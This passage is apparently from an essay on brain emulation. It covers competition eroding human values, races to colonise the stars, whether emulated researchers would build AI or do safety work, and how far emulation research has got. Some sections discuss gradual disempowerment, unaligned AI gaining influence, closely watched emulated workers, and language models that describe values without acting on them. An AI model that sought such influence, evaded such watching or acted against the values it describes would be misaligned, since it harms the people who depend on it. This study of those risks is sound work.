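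## Whether competition would wear human values away

A clan's aims could also change without a merger or any member changing her mind, if emulations with other values multiplied faster. The makers of the first emulations might choose good people, test them thoroughly and train them well, and still find a few years later that most of the population wanted something else.

### How quickly a small advantage adds up

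Suppose that 99 percent of emulations hold the values their makers intended. The other 1 percent hold values that let them multiply 5 percent faster each period, perhaps because they take no time off and spend the extra earnings on more copies. The ratio of the first group to the second starts at 99 and falls by a factor of 1.05 each period, so the two groups are equal after t periods, where 1.05^t = 99. This gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94. If a period is a week, emulations with the intended values lose their majority in less than two years. After another 94 weeks, they are down to 1 percent.

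Better screening at the start would not delay this for long. If only one emulation in a million held the other values, ten thousand times fewer than before, the groups would be equal after 283 weeks, or about five and a half years, which is only three times as long. The size of the advantage matters much more. With an advantage of only 0.5 percent a week, the original 1 percent would need almost 18 years to catch up.

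An advantage of 5 percent a week is large. In an economy that doubles every month, those with the advantage would grow by about 23 percent a week while everyone else grew by 17 percent. Hanson expects the emulation era to last only a year or two, so even selection this strong might not finish before the era ends. Whoever came next would still inherit the changed population.

The calculation assumes that copies inherit values exactly, that the values themselves cause the faster growth, and that nobody interferes. Inspectors could cancel the whole advantage by catching one in 21 of the fast-multiplying emulations each week and restoring them to an earlier state. But they would have to inspect everywhere, because the fast-multiplying group could keep growing in any country that kept inspectors out.

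### Bostrom's two bad futures

How worrying this is depends on which values competition favours. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced minds and culture and will probably keep producing good things. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of planets, anyone able to think about the question would still live on one of the exceptions. Our own history is therefore poor evidence that progress was likely. Even if progress was likely, it might not continue. Bostrom described two ways life could become ever more complex while everything people value disappeared.

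One scenario, called "The Mindless Outsourcers", starts with ordinary emulations. Neuroscience advances until engineers can separate a mind into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An emulation starts to wonder why she should keep her own arithmetic module when she can rent a better one. She replaces it, then her language module, and eventually hires an executive module to study her goals and manage her life. Emulations who still do their own thinking may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those who outsource.

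Eventually there may be single modules and vast colonies of modules, but nothing organised like a person. Bostrom compared the colonies to corporations, which are complicated and capable, though few people believe they can feel pain. If the colonies felt nothing either, this rich society would in a sense be uninhabited. Bostrom allowed that human-sized minds might be the most efficient arrangement, since a mathematics module may have to fit a particular language module, but he saw no compelling reason to be confident of this.

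In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the traits behind them helped their ancestors to reproduce, but those traits may not remain advantageous. The fittest emulation might do dull, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom considered the hope that play would survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow one, and jokes or poems might similarly show a mind's abilities. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which emulations would not need because they reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect an emulation's abilities directly, which might make displaying them unnecessary. And some display is wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed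 by destroying their own wealth.

Competition could remove human values from companies as well as from minds. Suppose a company that makes cooling pumps for data centres replaces its engineers with design software, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a management program, each time because the replacement is cheaper. Its shareholders then sell to a fund also run by software. Some writers use the term "ascended economy" for one in which every company has done this and the companies trade mainly with one another. Such an economy could keep building mines, factories and spacecraft without benefiting anyone.

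A good objection to this picture is that companies are tied to human wants through their customers and owners. Some companies sell to people, others supply those companies, and people own the shares. A power company and a solar panel maker could in principle sell only to each other, but investors would have no reason to fund them without getting something in return. The link to human wants would have to break by accident, perhaps through small errors at each of a hundred layers of suppliers, or because a rich founder endowed a company to grow for its own sake. It could also weaken gradually, since owners who spend their profits will hold a shrinking share of wealth compared with funds that reinvest everything.

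An emulation economy near subsistence mostly produces what its workers need to keep running, so it is already fairly close to a closed loop. But the workers are people, and some of them may enjoy their lives. If they outsourced so much of themselves that they ceased to exist, the loop could continue without them.

### Why Bostrom turned to a singleton

Bostrom called minds that keep both their consciousness and their interests "eudaemonic". They could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying, or they could survive without falling in number while their share of the world's wealth fell towards zero. Unlike Hanson, he considered the second outcome a disaster too, because other minds would use up resources that could have supported far more worthwhile lives.

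One remedy is to stop other kinds of mind from arising. Bostrom thought that engineers could reduce copying errors to almost nothing by checking each copy against the original. But a mind can also change when it exchanges modules, gains new abilities, grows up or learns from others, and a society would have to forbid experiment to prevent all of that. The remedy would probably come too late anyway, because the 1 percent would be there from the start. Bostrom wrote that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up their leisure to make more.

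As a partial safeguard he suggested, much as Shulman did, that an unchanged copy could check the altered emulation and undo the change.

The other remedy is for a government to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, a tax that removed the 5 percent advantage would hold the ratio at 99 to 1. Bostrom preferred this to a ban because companies could still outsource where it was most useful. He didn't want to eliminate non-eudaemonic minds, since many would be harmless and some would create wealth that eudaemonic minds could share.

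People who valued eudaemonic minds could voluntarily pay for them, but Bostrom doubted that they would pay enough. More productive competitors might rob these donors or get laws passed in the competitors' favour. The donors or their successors might change their values. And if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave the others to pay.

A single country could not solve the problem either, because selection would start again between countries. A national ban on superorganisms might not last for the same reason. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax before it had fallen behind. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside rivals. He thought a singleton could be as minimal as a stable alliance of powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

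He also considered whether eudaemonic minds might survive a general war. If fighters could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic minds might bargain their way into the winning one and be safe afterwards. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, and war would be a destructive and dangerous way to create it.

The argument depends on the default course of evolution being bad, and Bostrom wrote that we have no strong reason to believe or reject this. He also warned that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He left open what anyone should do now.

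Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines the same problem and finds two more solutions. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Besides a world government, strong coordination among many powers could prevent an evolutionary future, as could a strong defensive advantage, which would let each community ignore its more efficient neighbours.

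Assadi argues that a person would have to be very confident of at least one of these to dismiss the danger. Suppose someone gives a world government a 50 percent chance, strong coordination a 40 percent chance if there is no world government, and a defensive advantage a 30 percent chance if there is neither. That leaves a 21 percent chance (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) of a future with none of them. Some of those futures might turn out well, since a future that nobody chose isn't necessarily bad.

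Recent history makes competition look weaker than this. Assadi thinks that restricting nuclear power hurts countries economically, for instance, yet many countries do it and survive. Assadi's explanation is that technology has changed too quickly for selection to settle on the best institutions for any one stage, and that selection may catch up when invention slows. An emulation economy would also change fast at first, so the particular skills that selection favored would keep changing. But selection would probably favor a willingness to work long hours and spend the proceeds on copies at every stage.

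### Races for empty stars

Even if emulations respected all existing property, nobody yet owns the resources around other stars. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, built a model of the race to claim them. A seed, which might be a small automated spacecraft, lands at a star, builds up an economy there for a while and then launches more seeds. Let R be the resources available to the colony at launch, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the journey. The number of survivors is then

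G = R / (C · A)

At the front of the wave of colonisation, where every star ahead is empty, colonists travel at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1 or more. If G were greater than 1, some colonists could launch sooner or fly further, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead, and their descendants would form the new front. G therefore falls to 1, which means that each colony at the front leaves one successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

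This makes tough seeds extremely valuable. If the risk is the same for every mile and one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that can go twice as far at the same total risk has a one in a million chance of surviving the trip, which is the square root of one in a trillion. A million of these seeds are therefore worth a trillion plain ones.

Hanson's later, less technical *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) described what this would mean for the colonists. They divert few resources from growth or travel to luxuries, and they don't care what happens to a star system after their seeds have left. Hanson thought they could still find value and happiness in their lives, and he said he was neither praising this future nor warning against it. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

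The assumptions are that colonists start with varied preferences, that no one enforces property rights in empty star systems, and that the race lasts for many generations. The last assumption may be wrong. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that long-range colonisation involves few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. If the faster type gained 5 percent on the others per generation, its ratio to them would rise by only about 16 percent over three generations.

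Hanson also described a period in which a government could still prevent the race. As long as the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, later and better ships sent from there can overtake any colonists who break the rules. A singleton that formed after growth and innovation slowed down could not catch them, so it would be too late to control the frontier.

### What selection would make minds want

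The models don't imply that competition favours stupid or reckless minds. In *Evolved Desires*, a December 2008 post, Hanson used results from evolutionary theory to predict what competing creatures would want. He argued that sexual reproduction favours creatures who value resources for a child half as much as resources for themselves, and so discount the future by half each generation, because a parent shares only half her genes with her child. Creatures that reproduce by copying have no such reason to discount the future, so competition among emulations should favour more patience than evolution gave us.

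Competition should also favour caution about some risks and indifference to others. Suppose a clan can either grow by a factor of 1.5 every period or take a gamble that multiplies its size by 4 half the time and by 0.1 the other half. The gamble has a higher average, 2.05. But if the whole clan stakes everything on it every period, a typical run of 20 periods contains ten wins and ten losses, which shrink the clan to 0.4^10, or about a ten-thousandth, of its original size. A clan that always took the safe option would grow to more than 3,000 times its original size.

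If each copy took the gamble separately, wins and losses would average out, so the clan would do better by gambling. Hanson concluded that selection favours creatures who are terrified of global catastrophe, mildly concerned about car accidents and quite indifferent to contests within their own lineage.

A lineage's final size is proportional to the product of its growth factors over many periods, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the risks in different periods are independent, a creature that cares about its lineage's size in the distant future should choose, in each period, whatever gives the highest expected logarithm of growth. Hanson pointed out that this holds for a wide range of attitudes to the final outcome.

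Shulman argued that evolved minds would be much more willing to gamble. The resources within reach are finite, so a lineage that wanted as large a share as possible would value a 1 percent chance of taking everything as much as a peaceful, equal split with 99 others. Hanson replied that a war for the solar system would be only one of many times a lineage could die out over a trillion years. Selection could not have prepared creatures for the last such time, because no one would have lived through earlier ones.

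Yudkowsky accepted the point about cautious behaviour but not the claim about what the creatures would ultimately want. A lineage that ultimately wants the largest possible population would make the same cautious choices as one that wants the largest possible logarithm of its population. Selection couldn't favour one over the other because, he wrote, evolution "requires visible differences of behavior on which to operate".

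Hanson's view of the long run has varied. On a mailing list, Hanson (2003) wrote that without unified control over the universe nobody can take over evolution, and that the only natural preferences are those that produce the most progeny. In 2008 he complained that people kept treating as proven the claim that evolution selects for creatures who maximise their expected descendants, which he said was false.

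In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he doubted that other values could survive for very long, because the conditions that supported them might not last. A reader agreed that evolution would probably produce beings who consciously pursue their own long-run fitness, but was less gloomy about it because selection also produced the instincts we like.

### Copying the winning strategy

Yudkowsky's remark about visible behaviour suggests a good reply to Bostrom. In the earlier example, the 1 percent increase their share only because the 99 percent act differently. Suppose instead that the 99 percent, who want the distant future to be full of happy people, work as hard, save as much and guard their property as well as rivals who want only copies of themselves. The ratio then stays at 99 to 1, and once competition eases, the 99 percent can spend their savings on the future they wanted.

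The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind in 2013. Its first premise, quoted in the critical paper *Should we expect the future to be good*, is that if each generation makes the next according to its own values, those who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. Selection then favours patience, whatever the long-term goal. It might eliminate the wish for a comfortable year without changing anyone's hopes for the next million years. The paper argues in reply that a vast number of unknown factors will shape the future, so no one has a principled way to say how likely it is to be good.

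Christiano (2019) stated a similar idea about AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a comparable strategy that would win them about as much flexible influence.

The reply also applies to the race to colonize space. A spacecraft that carries instructions to build happy societies after the race needs slightly more memory than one that carries none. If this slows it by one part in a billion, it will be ten light years behind after a journey of ten billion light years, about two typical gaps between stars in our part of the galaxy. Over an infinite distance even that slowdown would lose the race, but the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race covers a finite distance.

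Hanson described much the same possibility in his account of the frontier. Colonists could leave a few members behind at each star without losing much speed, so the race would select against this only weakly. Since settled stars are easy to defend, those few would determine who lived in the region long afterwards. Even a rather arbitrary preference could spread through most of the colonised universe if it slowed colonists very little during the race.

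Some values, however, can't be postponed. An emulation who wants music and friends this year has to spend time on them this year. To match a rival who never stops working, she would have to put them off until competition eases, which may never happen. Most people care a great deal about their own near future, so ordinary emulations would be poor at putting off what they value. The makers would have to scan people with unusual patience and strong hopes for the distant future, which is a form of value-aligned design.

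An emulation also cannot use this strategy when a rival's advantage comes from how his mind is built. She can match the outsourcers' prices only by becoming one herself. She could leave instructions for someone to rebuild a person like her later, but she would depend on the outsourcers, or on whoever defeated them, to carry out the instructions.

Even a patient emulation might not keep her aims through a long wait. Living like a miser for a thousand years of her own experience may turn her into one, whereas a computer can preserve a written instruction almost perfectly by comparing several copies of it. A clan could protect her by storing her original state and restarting it after the competition ended, if those in charge still wanted to.

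In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Wei Dai raised further doubts. People might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. They might also care less about the long term than they would after careful thought, and an AI that followed their wishes would act on that mistake. Christiano expected such people to lose some influence once rather than continually. Dai answered that a single loss could still mean losing much of the value of the universe. Christiano agreed that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

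Finally, copying a strategy doesn't help if it destroys what everyone is competing for. If two clans burn the same stars for fuel, or fight a war over them, equal effort may leave each with half of the little that remains. Patient minds have an advantage here over minds that want only to expand, because they can stop burning stars once there are no empty ones left to reach. They do much better still if they can agree beforehand not to race.

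### Whether drift is a special fault of machines

Hanson usually answers worries about machines' values by saying that human values have always changed from one generation to the next. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) makes a related point about a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson summarises part of their case as the claim that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. His title suggests the objection that such a general claim seems to give reason to fear any descendants who live in a changed world, whether or not they are machines.

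Commenters on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* disputed what follows from this. One mocked the idea that we should be fairly relaxed about machines murdering us within a decade, since nobody can guarantee that future humans will keep our values either. Someone replied that Hanson expects AIs to start out somewhat human-like, but added that earlier humans wouldn't endorse value drift in their human descendants either, and that AI makes the problem urgent because everything changes faster.

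Hanson is right that value drift isn't unique to machines, and emulations are a good example because they are both people and software. But his comparison may only show that we should worry about human drift too. Speed also matters in practice, because emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would live through a century in about five weeks. Their values could change as much as ours have since the 1920s in less time than a human parliament may take to debate a bill.

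Selection is stronger among copies than among families, because a copy keeps her original's motives, while a hardworking parent may have a lazy child. Saved copies of older minds give emulations a defence against drifting values that no earlier society had. But this defence only works if emulations listen to those older minds, and competition may favour those who don't.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument about AI without emulations in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose influence without any machine seizing power. Losing influence in one area can also make the other areas harder to correct, for instance when companies that no longer need workers use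 their wealth to influence the law.

Emulations would slow part of this process. Companies and governments that run on emulated workers still depend on people of a kind, so they have some reason to keep those people willing to work, but much less reason to look after biological humans. They would need the emulations only until something cheaper could do the work.

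## Whether emulations would soon build artificial minds of another kind

That cheaper worker could be an AI built from scratch, possibly by emulated researchers. Someone would have to give it goals, so if it arrived soon after the first emulations, copying human brains would only have postponed the alignment problem.

Shulman raised this with Hanson in 2008, in a comment on Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*. He asked Hanson to imagine studying the relevant research for a hundred years in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies that each ran a thousand times faster than a human. He asked whether Hanson's experience of AI research really gave him reason to think those copies couldn't build a superhuman AI within a month. He then asked the same question about a million, a billion and a trillion minds like that of the mathematician John von Neumann.

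An emulation would have to run about 110,000 times faster than a human to fit a century of study into eight hours. Over the following month, the million copies would do about 83 million years of research in total.

They would also have better data about brains than any neuroscientist has had. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that no method yet records every electrical pulse from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. With an emulation, a researcher could stop the program, read the state of every simulated cell, change one connection and rerun the same minute. Shulman expected such experiments to show precisely how human minds work and to guide the design of the AI.

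### A month or a thousand years

Hanson did not answer the question directly, since his post set aside other forms of machine intelligence. But he wrote there that groups would try larger reorganisations of emulated minds and find the easy improvements first, and that the rest would be "very hard to crack". He allowed that such a rich society might manage it anyway.

Hanson also expected the emulation era to last only a year or two in calendar time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects a further jump in growth within a similar time of the first. A human investor would not find that much more reassuring than Shulman's month. But Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that emulations would typically run at a thousand times human speed, so they would experience one calendar year as a thousand years.

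The era would last even that long only if AI were extremely hard to design. Suppose there are a trillion emulations and one in a thousand works on AI at the typical speed. In a year, these researchers would do a trillion years of research, about 12,000 times as much as Shulman's team does in its month.

But computing power, rather than researchers' time, might limit how soon emulations could build such minds. Shulman asked about AI that programmers write by hand, where the main obstacle may be a lack of good ideas. Companies now make AI by training it on large computers, and speeding up the researchers doesn't speed up those computers. If a training run takes three months, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences a 250-year wait for the result. Her employer also can't use the same hardware to run more researchers during the training run. This makes a month look optimistic,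 but it gives little reason to expect a delay of decades.

Most emulations would have good reason to oppose building a new kind of AI, because it would take their jobs as they had taken ours. But the first clan or company to own such an AI could make a fortune from it. To prevent this, a ban would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years of the emulations' subjective time.

### Emulations as safety researchers

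Salamon reached a similar conclusion in a talk on her joint work with Shulman. She argued that if human researchers can design a general AI, simulated ones can design it faster, so a world with emulations ends either in AI or in some permanent halt to research. The stable outcomes she listed were totalitarianism, human extinction, and an intelligence explosion, either controlled or uncontrolled by people. She did not include emulation among them, but thought that going through it first would probably improve the odds of a controlled explosion.

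Her main reason was time. The United States built an atomic bomb four years before the next country did. If an emulation project had the same lead, and enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. Without a rival close behind, the project would also have less reason to skip them.

Salamon also expected computers to seem slower to emulations. Under what Yudkowsky jokingly calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Salamon said this law would stop holding for emulations, because they speed up whenever their computers do. That would help them keep track of the AI programs they were testing. The number of computers would still grow, but even if it doubled every month, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience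 83 years between doublings.

Finally, a project could give each thoroughly tested copy a narrow, closely watched role. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. She thought moral objections might rule out this approach. Even without such controls, emulations might consider long-term consequences, because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen technology transform their lives.

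The time helps only if the project spends it on safety, since the same fast researchers can also make AI more powerful. Suppose a team needs 200 years of its own time to build a powerful AI and another 300 to make it safe. At a thousand times human speed, it could finish the powerful version in about ten weeks and would then have to hold it back for another sixteen. Rivals and governments might well tolerate a delay of sixteen weeks, but they would not tolerate one of 300 years. The researchers, however, would experience all 300 years with access to the unsafe AI, and they would have to stay committed to safety throughout. If a rival had equally fast emulations, the advantage would disappear.

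The speed itself is doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that emulations on current hardware could run at up to about five times human speed. The program has to update every neuron once for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors have to exchange results before the next update. At a thousand times human speed, each update and exchange would have to finish in a ten-millionth of a second, which is less time than a message takes to cross the network and return.

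At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 years of thought rather than 4,000. Chips built for emulation might run faster, and the memo's numbers are rough. The language model Claude helped write the memo and produced most of the calculations in its appendices.

The memo also questions whether an emulation would be the more trustworthy researcher. It argues that developers can see more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, and that they put far more work into testing the model. This is a fair point about people today, but a weaker one about emulations, because developers could inspect every simulated cell. For both emulations and language models, the harder task is to work out what the activity means.

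### Two transitions instead of one

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation depends on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in all three also speeds up brain-like AI, which uses some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that an AI based on a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human. A poor copy of a whole brain might do some human tasks but be alien in other respects. If a team discovered how the brain learns before it could scan anyone's memories and attachments, it could use that learning method to program a capable worker that lacked, for example, a woman's fondness for her brother. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* argues that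 brain-like AI will probably arrive first because using an insight about brains is easier than working out every detail of one. It compares the question to guessing in 1900 whether the first flying machines would flap their wings.

Bostrom argued that even if emulation came first, the world would have to survive two dangerous transitions, one to emulations and another to AI. Suppose the first carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and the second carries 20 percent with emulations to help, or 25 percent without them. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent. Going straight to AI would be safer, even though emulations make the second transition less dangerous.

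Let d be the risk of going directly to AI, e the risk of the transition to emulations, and a the risk of the later transition to AI. The two routes are equally dangerous when

a = (d − e) / (1 − e)

With d at 25 percent and e at 10 percent, this gives 16.7 percent, so emulations would have to cut the risk from AI by a third to offset the risk they added. If e were 20 percent, they would have to cut the risk from AI to about 6 percent. If e were above 25 percent, even eliminating the risk from AI would not be enough. In his debate with Caplan, Hanson allowed up to a 30 percent chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year. At the top of that range, the risk would rule out the emulation route.

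Emulations would have to reduce the later risk even more if a campaign for emulation might produce brain-like AI instead. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of that, and brain-like AI carries a 30 percent risk because its makers don't fully understand what they have copied. Emulations would then have to cut the later risk to 11 percent for the campaign to break even.

These probabilities are invented, and the answer changes for someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous. If going directly to AI carries a 95 percent risk and emulations carry a 10 percent risk of their own, developing emulations first breaks even when it lowers the later risk from AI to 94.4 percent. Even a slightly larger reduction would justify it. People who agree about emulations can therefore disagree about whether to hope for them because they disagree about AI.

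### Koene's alternative to friendly AI

Randal Koene, a longtime advocate of emulation, rejects the idea that emulations should give people more time to work out how to make AI friendly, because he thinks friendly AI makes no sense as a goal. People want general AI because it would learn and adapt, and Koene thinks an adaptive mind with an unchangeable friendly goal is a contradiction. He also thinks it is unrealistic to expect the world to cooperate on building such a mind, which nobody knows how to do.

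In his 2011 abstract *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene starts from the claim that competition and selection operate everywhere. He argues that a thinking being needs rewards that push it to survive, but that some minds will learn to change what they find rewarding. He sees evidence that humans have already begun to do this. A mind that loses its fixed drives may become passive, kill itself or lose out to rivals with stronger drives. Koene concludes that a truly general superintelligent AI may be impossible, and that human intelligence may depend on a balance so delicate that most changes would endanger it.

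He therefore prefers to start from a working mind. He argues that emulation is the most conservative approach because it reproduces what the brain already does and gives access to every operation. People could then modify their own minds gradually and keep up with whatever else appears. Humans already live in a balance of power among beings of similar intelligence, and emulation would let them keep it.

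Learning a great deal while keeping the same goals is less clearly a contradiction than Koene suggests. A chess program can learn a great deal and still try to win, and a woman can learn accountancy and still love her brother. His argument is stronger for brains, where values may be hard to separate from skills, as Hanson also argued against Shulman. But then it also applies to emulations, which would have to change a great deal to keep up with designed minds. If most changes to a human mind are dangerous, people who avoid them fall behind. The balance also requires many people to become emulations, whereas Hanson expects most of the copies to come from a few hundred people.

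### How far brain emulation has got

All of this assumes that emulations come first, or at least could. By 2025, after decades of work on the worm *C. elegans*, nobody had faithfully emulated even its brain. The worm is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986 and have since made about ten more from individual worms.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts to simulate a working animal from its wiring. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, models everything from the channels that let charged particles into a worm's cells to the movement of its body. Researchers have measured only a few of those channels in the worm, so the modellers had to infer the rest from other animals. They check the model by comparing its movement with videos of real worms and its neural activity with recordings. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the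 version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, its neurons send signals to the body and get no sensory signals back. It doesn't yet learn, or follow smells and temperatures, as real worms do.

The 2026 memo calls a later model, BAAIWorm, the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. BAAIWorm can combine simple sensory signals, and it crawls in a realistic zigzag. But its connection strengths never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't model any particular worm. A realistic path is also a weak test of an emulation, because different internal workings could produce the same zigzag.

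A wiring map leaves out much of what the worm's neurons do. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals released away from their connections. Another team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. The networks predicted the second half of each recording from the first, but only about 20 seconds ahead.

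Larger brains are further from emulation, as the table shows.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Whole nervous system | Crawl and respond to simple signals |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain | Predict activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | Reproduce parts of the cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
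| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain | Run simplified neurons at 1/120 of real speed |

Human reviewers had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The human-scale simulation needed 14,000 graphics processors. It was meant to test whether computers could handle a simulation that large, not to reproduce anyone's mind.

Learning may be a bigger obstacle than scanning. A brain changes its own connections over hours and days, but the microscopes that can show those connections in detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same ones twice. According to the memo, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, while small chemical changes can alter mood, memory and personality. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore seem like the original at first but gradually become someone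 else. It could pass every test on its first day and have different values a month later, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on inherited human motives.

Some parts of brain emulation have progressed quickly. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI tools have since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the same project, suggests that models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for the low hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulated human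 brain "likely a few decades" away.

### Which technology is ahead

AI has advanced much faster, and by a route that Hanson and Shulman didn't discuss in 2008. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of human writing instead of coding the AI by hand or copying a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary to explain how this differs from emulation. A model trained on a woman's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it couldn't.

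According to the memo, language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, so nobody needs an emulation to supply one. But a model, like a fraudster who knows exactly what honesty requires, can describe a value accurately without acting on it.

Far fewer resources go to emulation than to AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The memo puts annual spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of billions for AI, roughly ten thousand times as much.

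Emulations would also be expensive at first. The memo estimates that running one would take about 20,000 high-end AI processors and cost around $40,000 an hour. Even if an emulation worked at five times human speed, her work would cost 40 times as much as a skilled human's. Hanson expected engineers to cut the cost of the first emulations by several orders of magnitude, which could close that gap. The gap with AI is much wider. A leading language model can produce a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation who takes several hours over it would cost more than $100,000 on the memo's figures. If the documents are equally good, an employer would want the emulation only for work that has to come from a human mind.

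Experts disagreed about how to reach human-level machine intelligence even before the recent advances. The reading-group guide reports a survey that asked which research approaches might contribute most to it. Among people at conferences on general AI, 46 percent named emulation among their answers, but no respondent from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, judged that Hanson's scenario was looking less likely because machine learning had progressed much faster than uploading.

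Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap for emulation, and Yudkowsky took part in an online debate on 9 January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), the debate covered the idea that if nobody can align powerful AI, people might be safer enhancing their own brains or merging with AI. Yudkowsky remained sceptical. He no longer has much hope for friendly AI either, because he thinks nobody can see how today's models work. The article replies that people are black boxes too, which is a reason for tolerance among equals but hardly a reason to give either kind of mind unchecked power.

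In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson wrote that it "may take centuries" for machines to outdo humans at almost all tasks, which would leave plenty of time for emulation to arrive first. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that he still expected emulation to come first as of 2024. He presented the scenario again in 2026 at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

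He also has a reason to want emulations to come first. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, he compares humanity to an older Microsoft engineer in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. The engineer should hope that Microsoft stays dominant, because his work fits its systems and newcomers would redesign everything from scratch. Likewise, human habits of mind would last longer in an economy of emulations. This is a good reason to prefer emulations, but not a reason to expect them first.

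Hanson would be right only if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments stopped it while emulation research continued. The memo gives only about a 1 percent chance both that emulations would be useful for safety and that countries would agree to hold AI back. That number is a guess, but given the evidence in 2026, Hanson's order, with emulations first, does seem unlikely.

If AI comes first, it might build the emulations, a possibility Salamon also raised. The memo estimates that this would take about a year even with superintelligent help. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The people in charge would have to trust the AI with that work, so they would need to have addressed its values before the first emulation ran.
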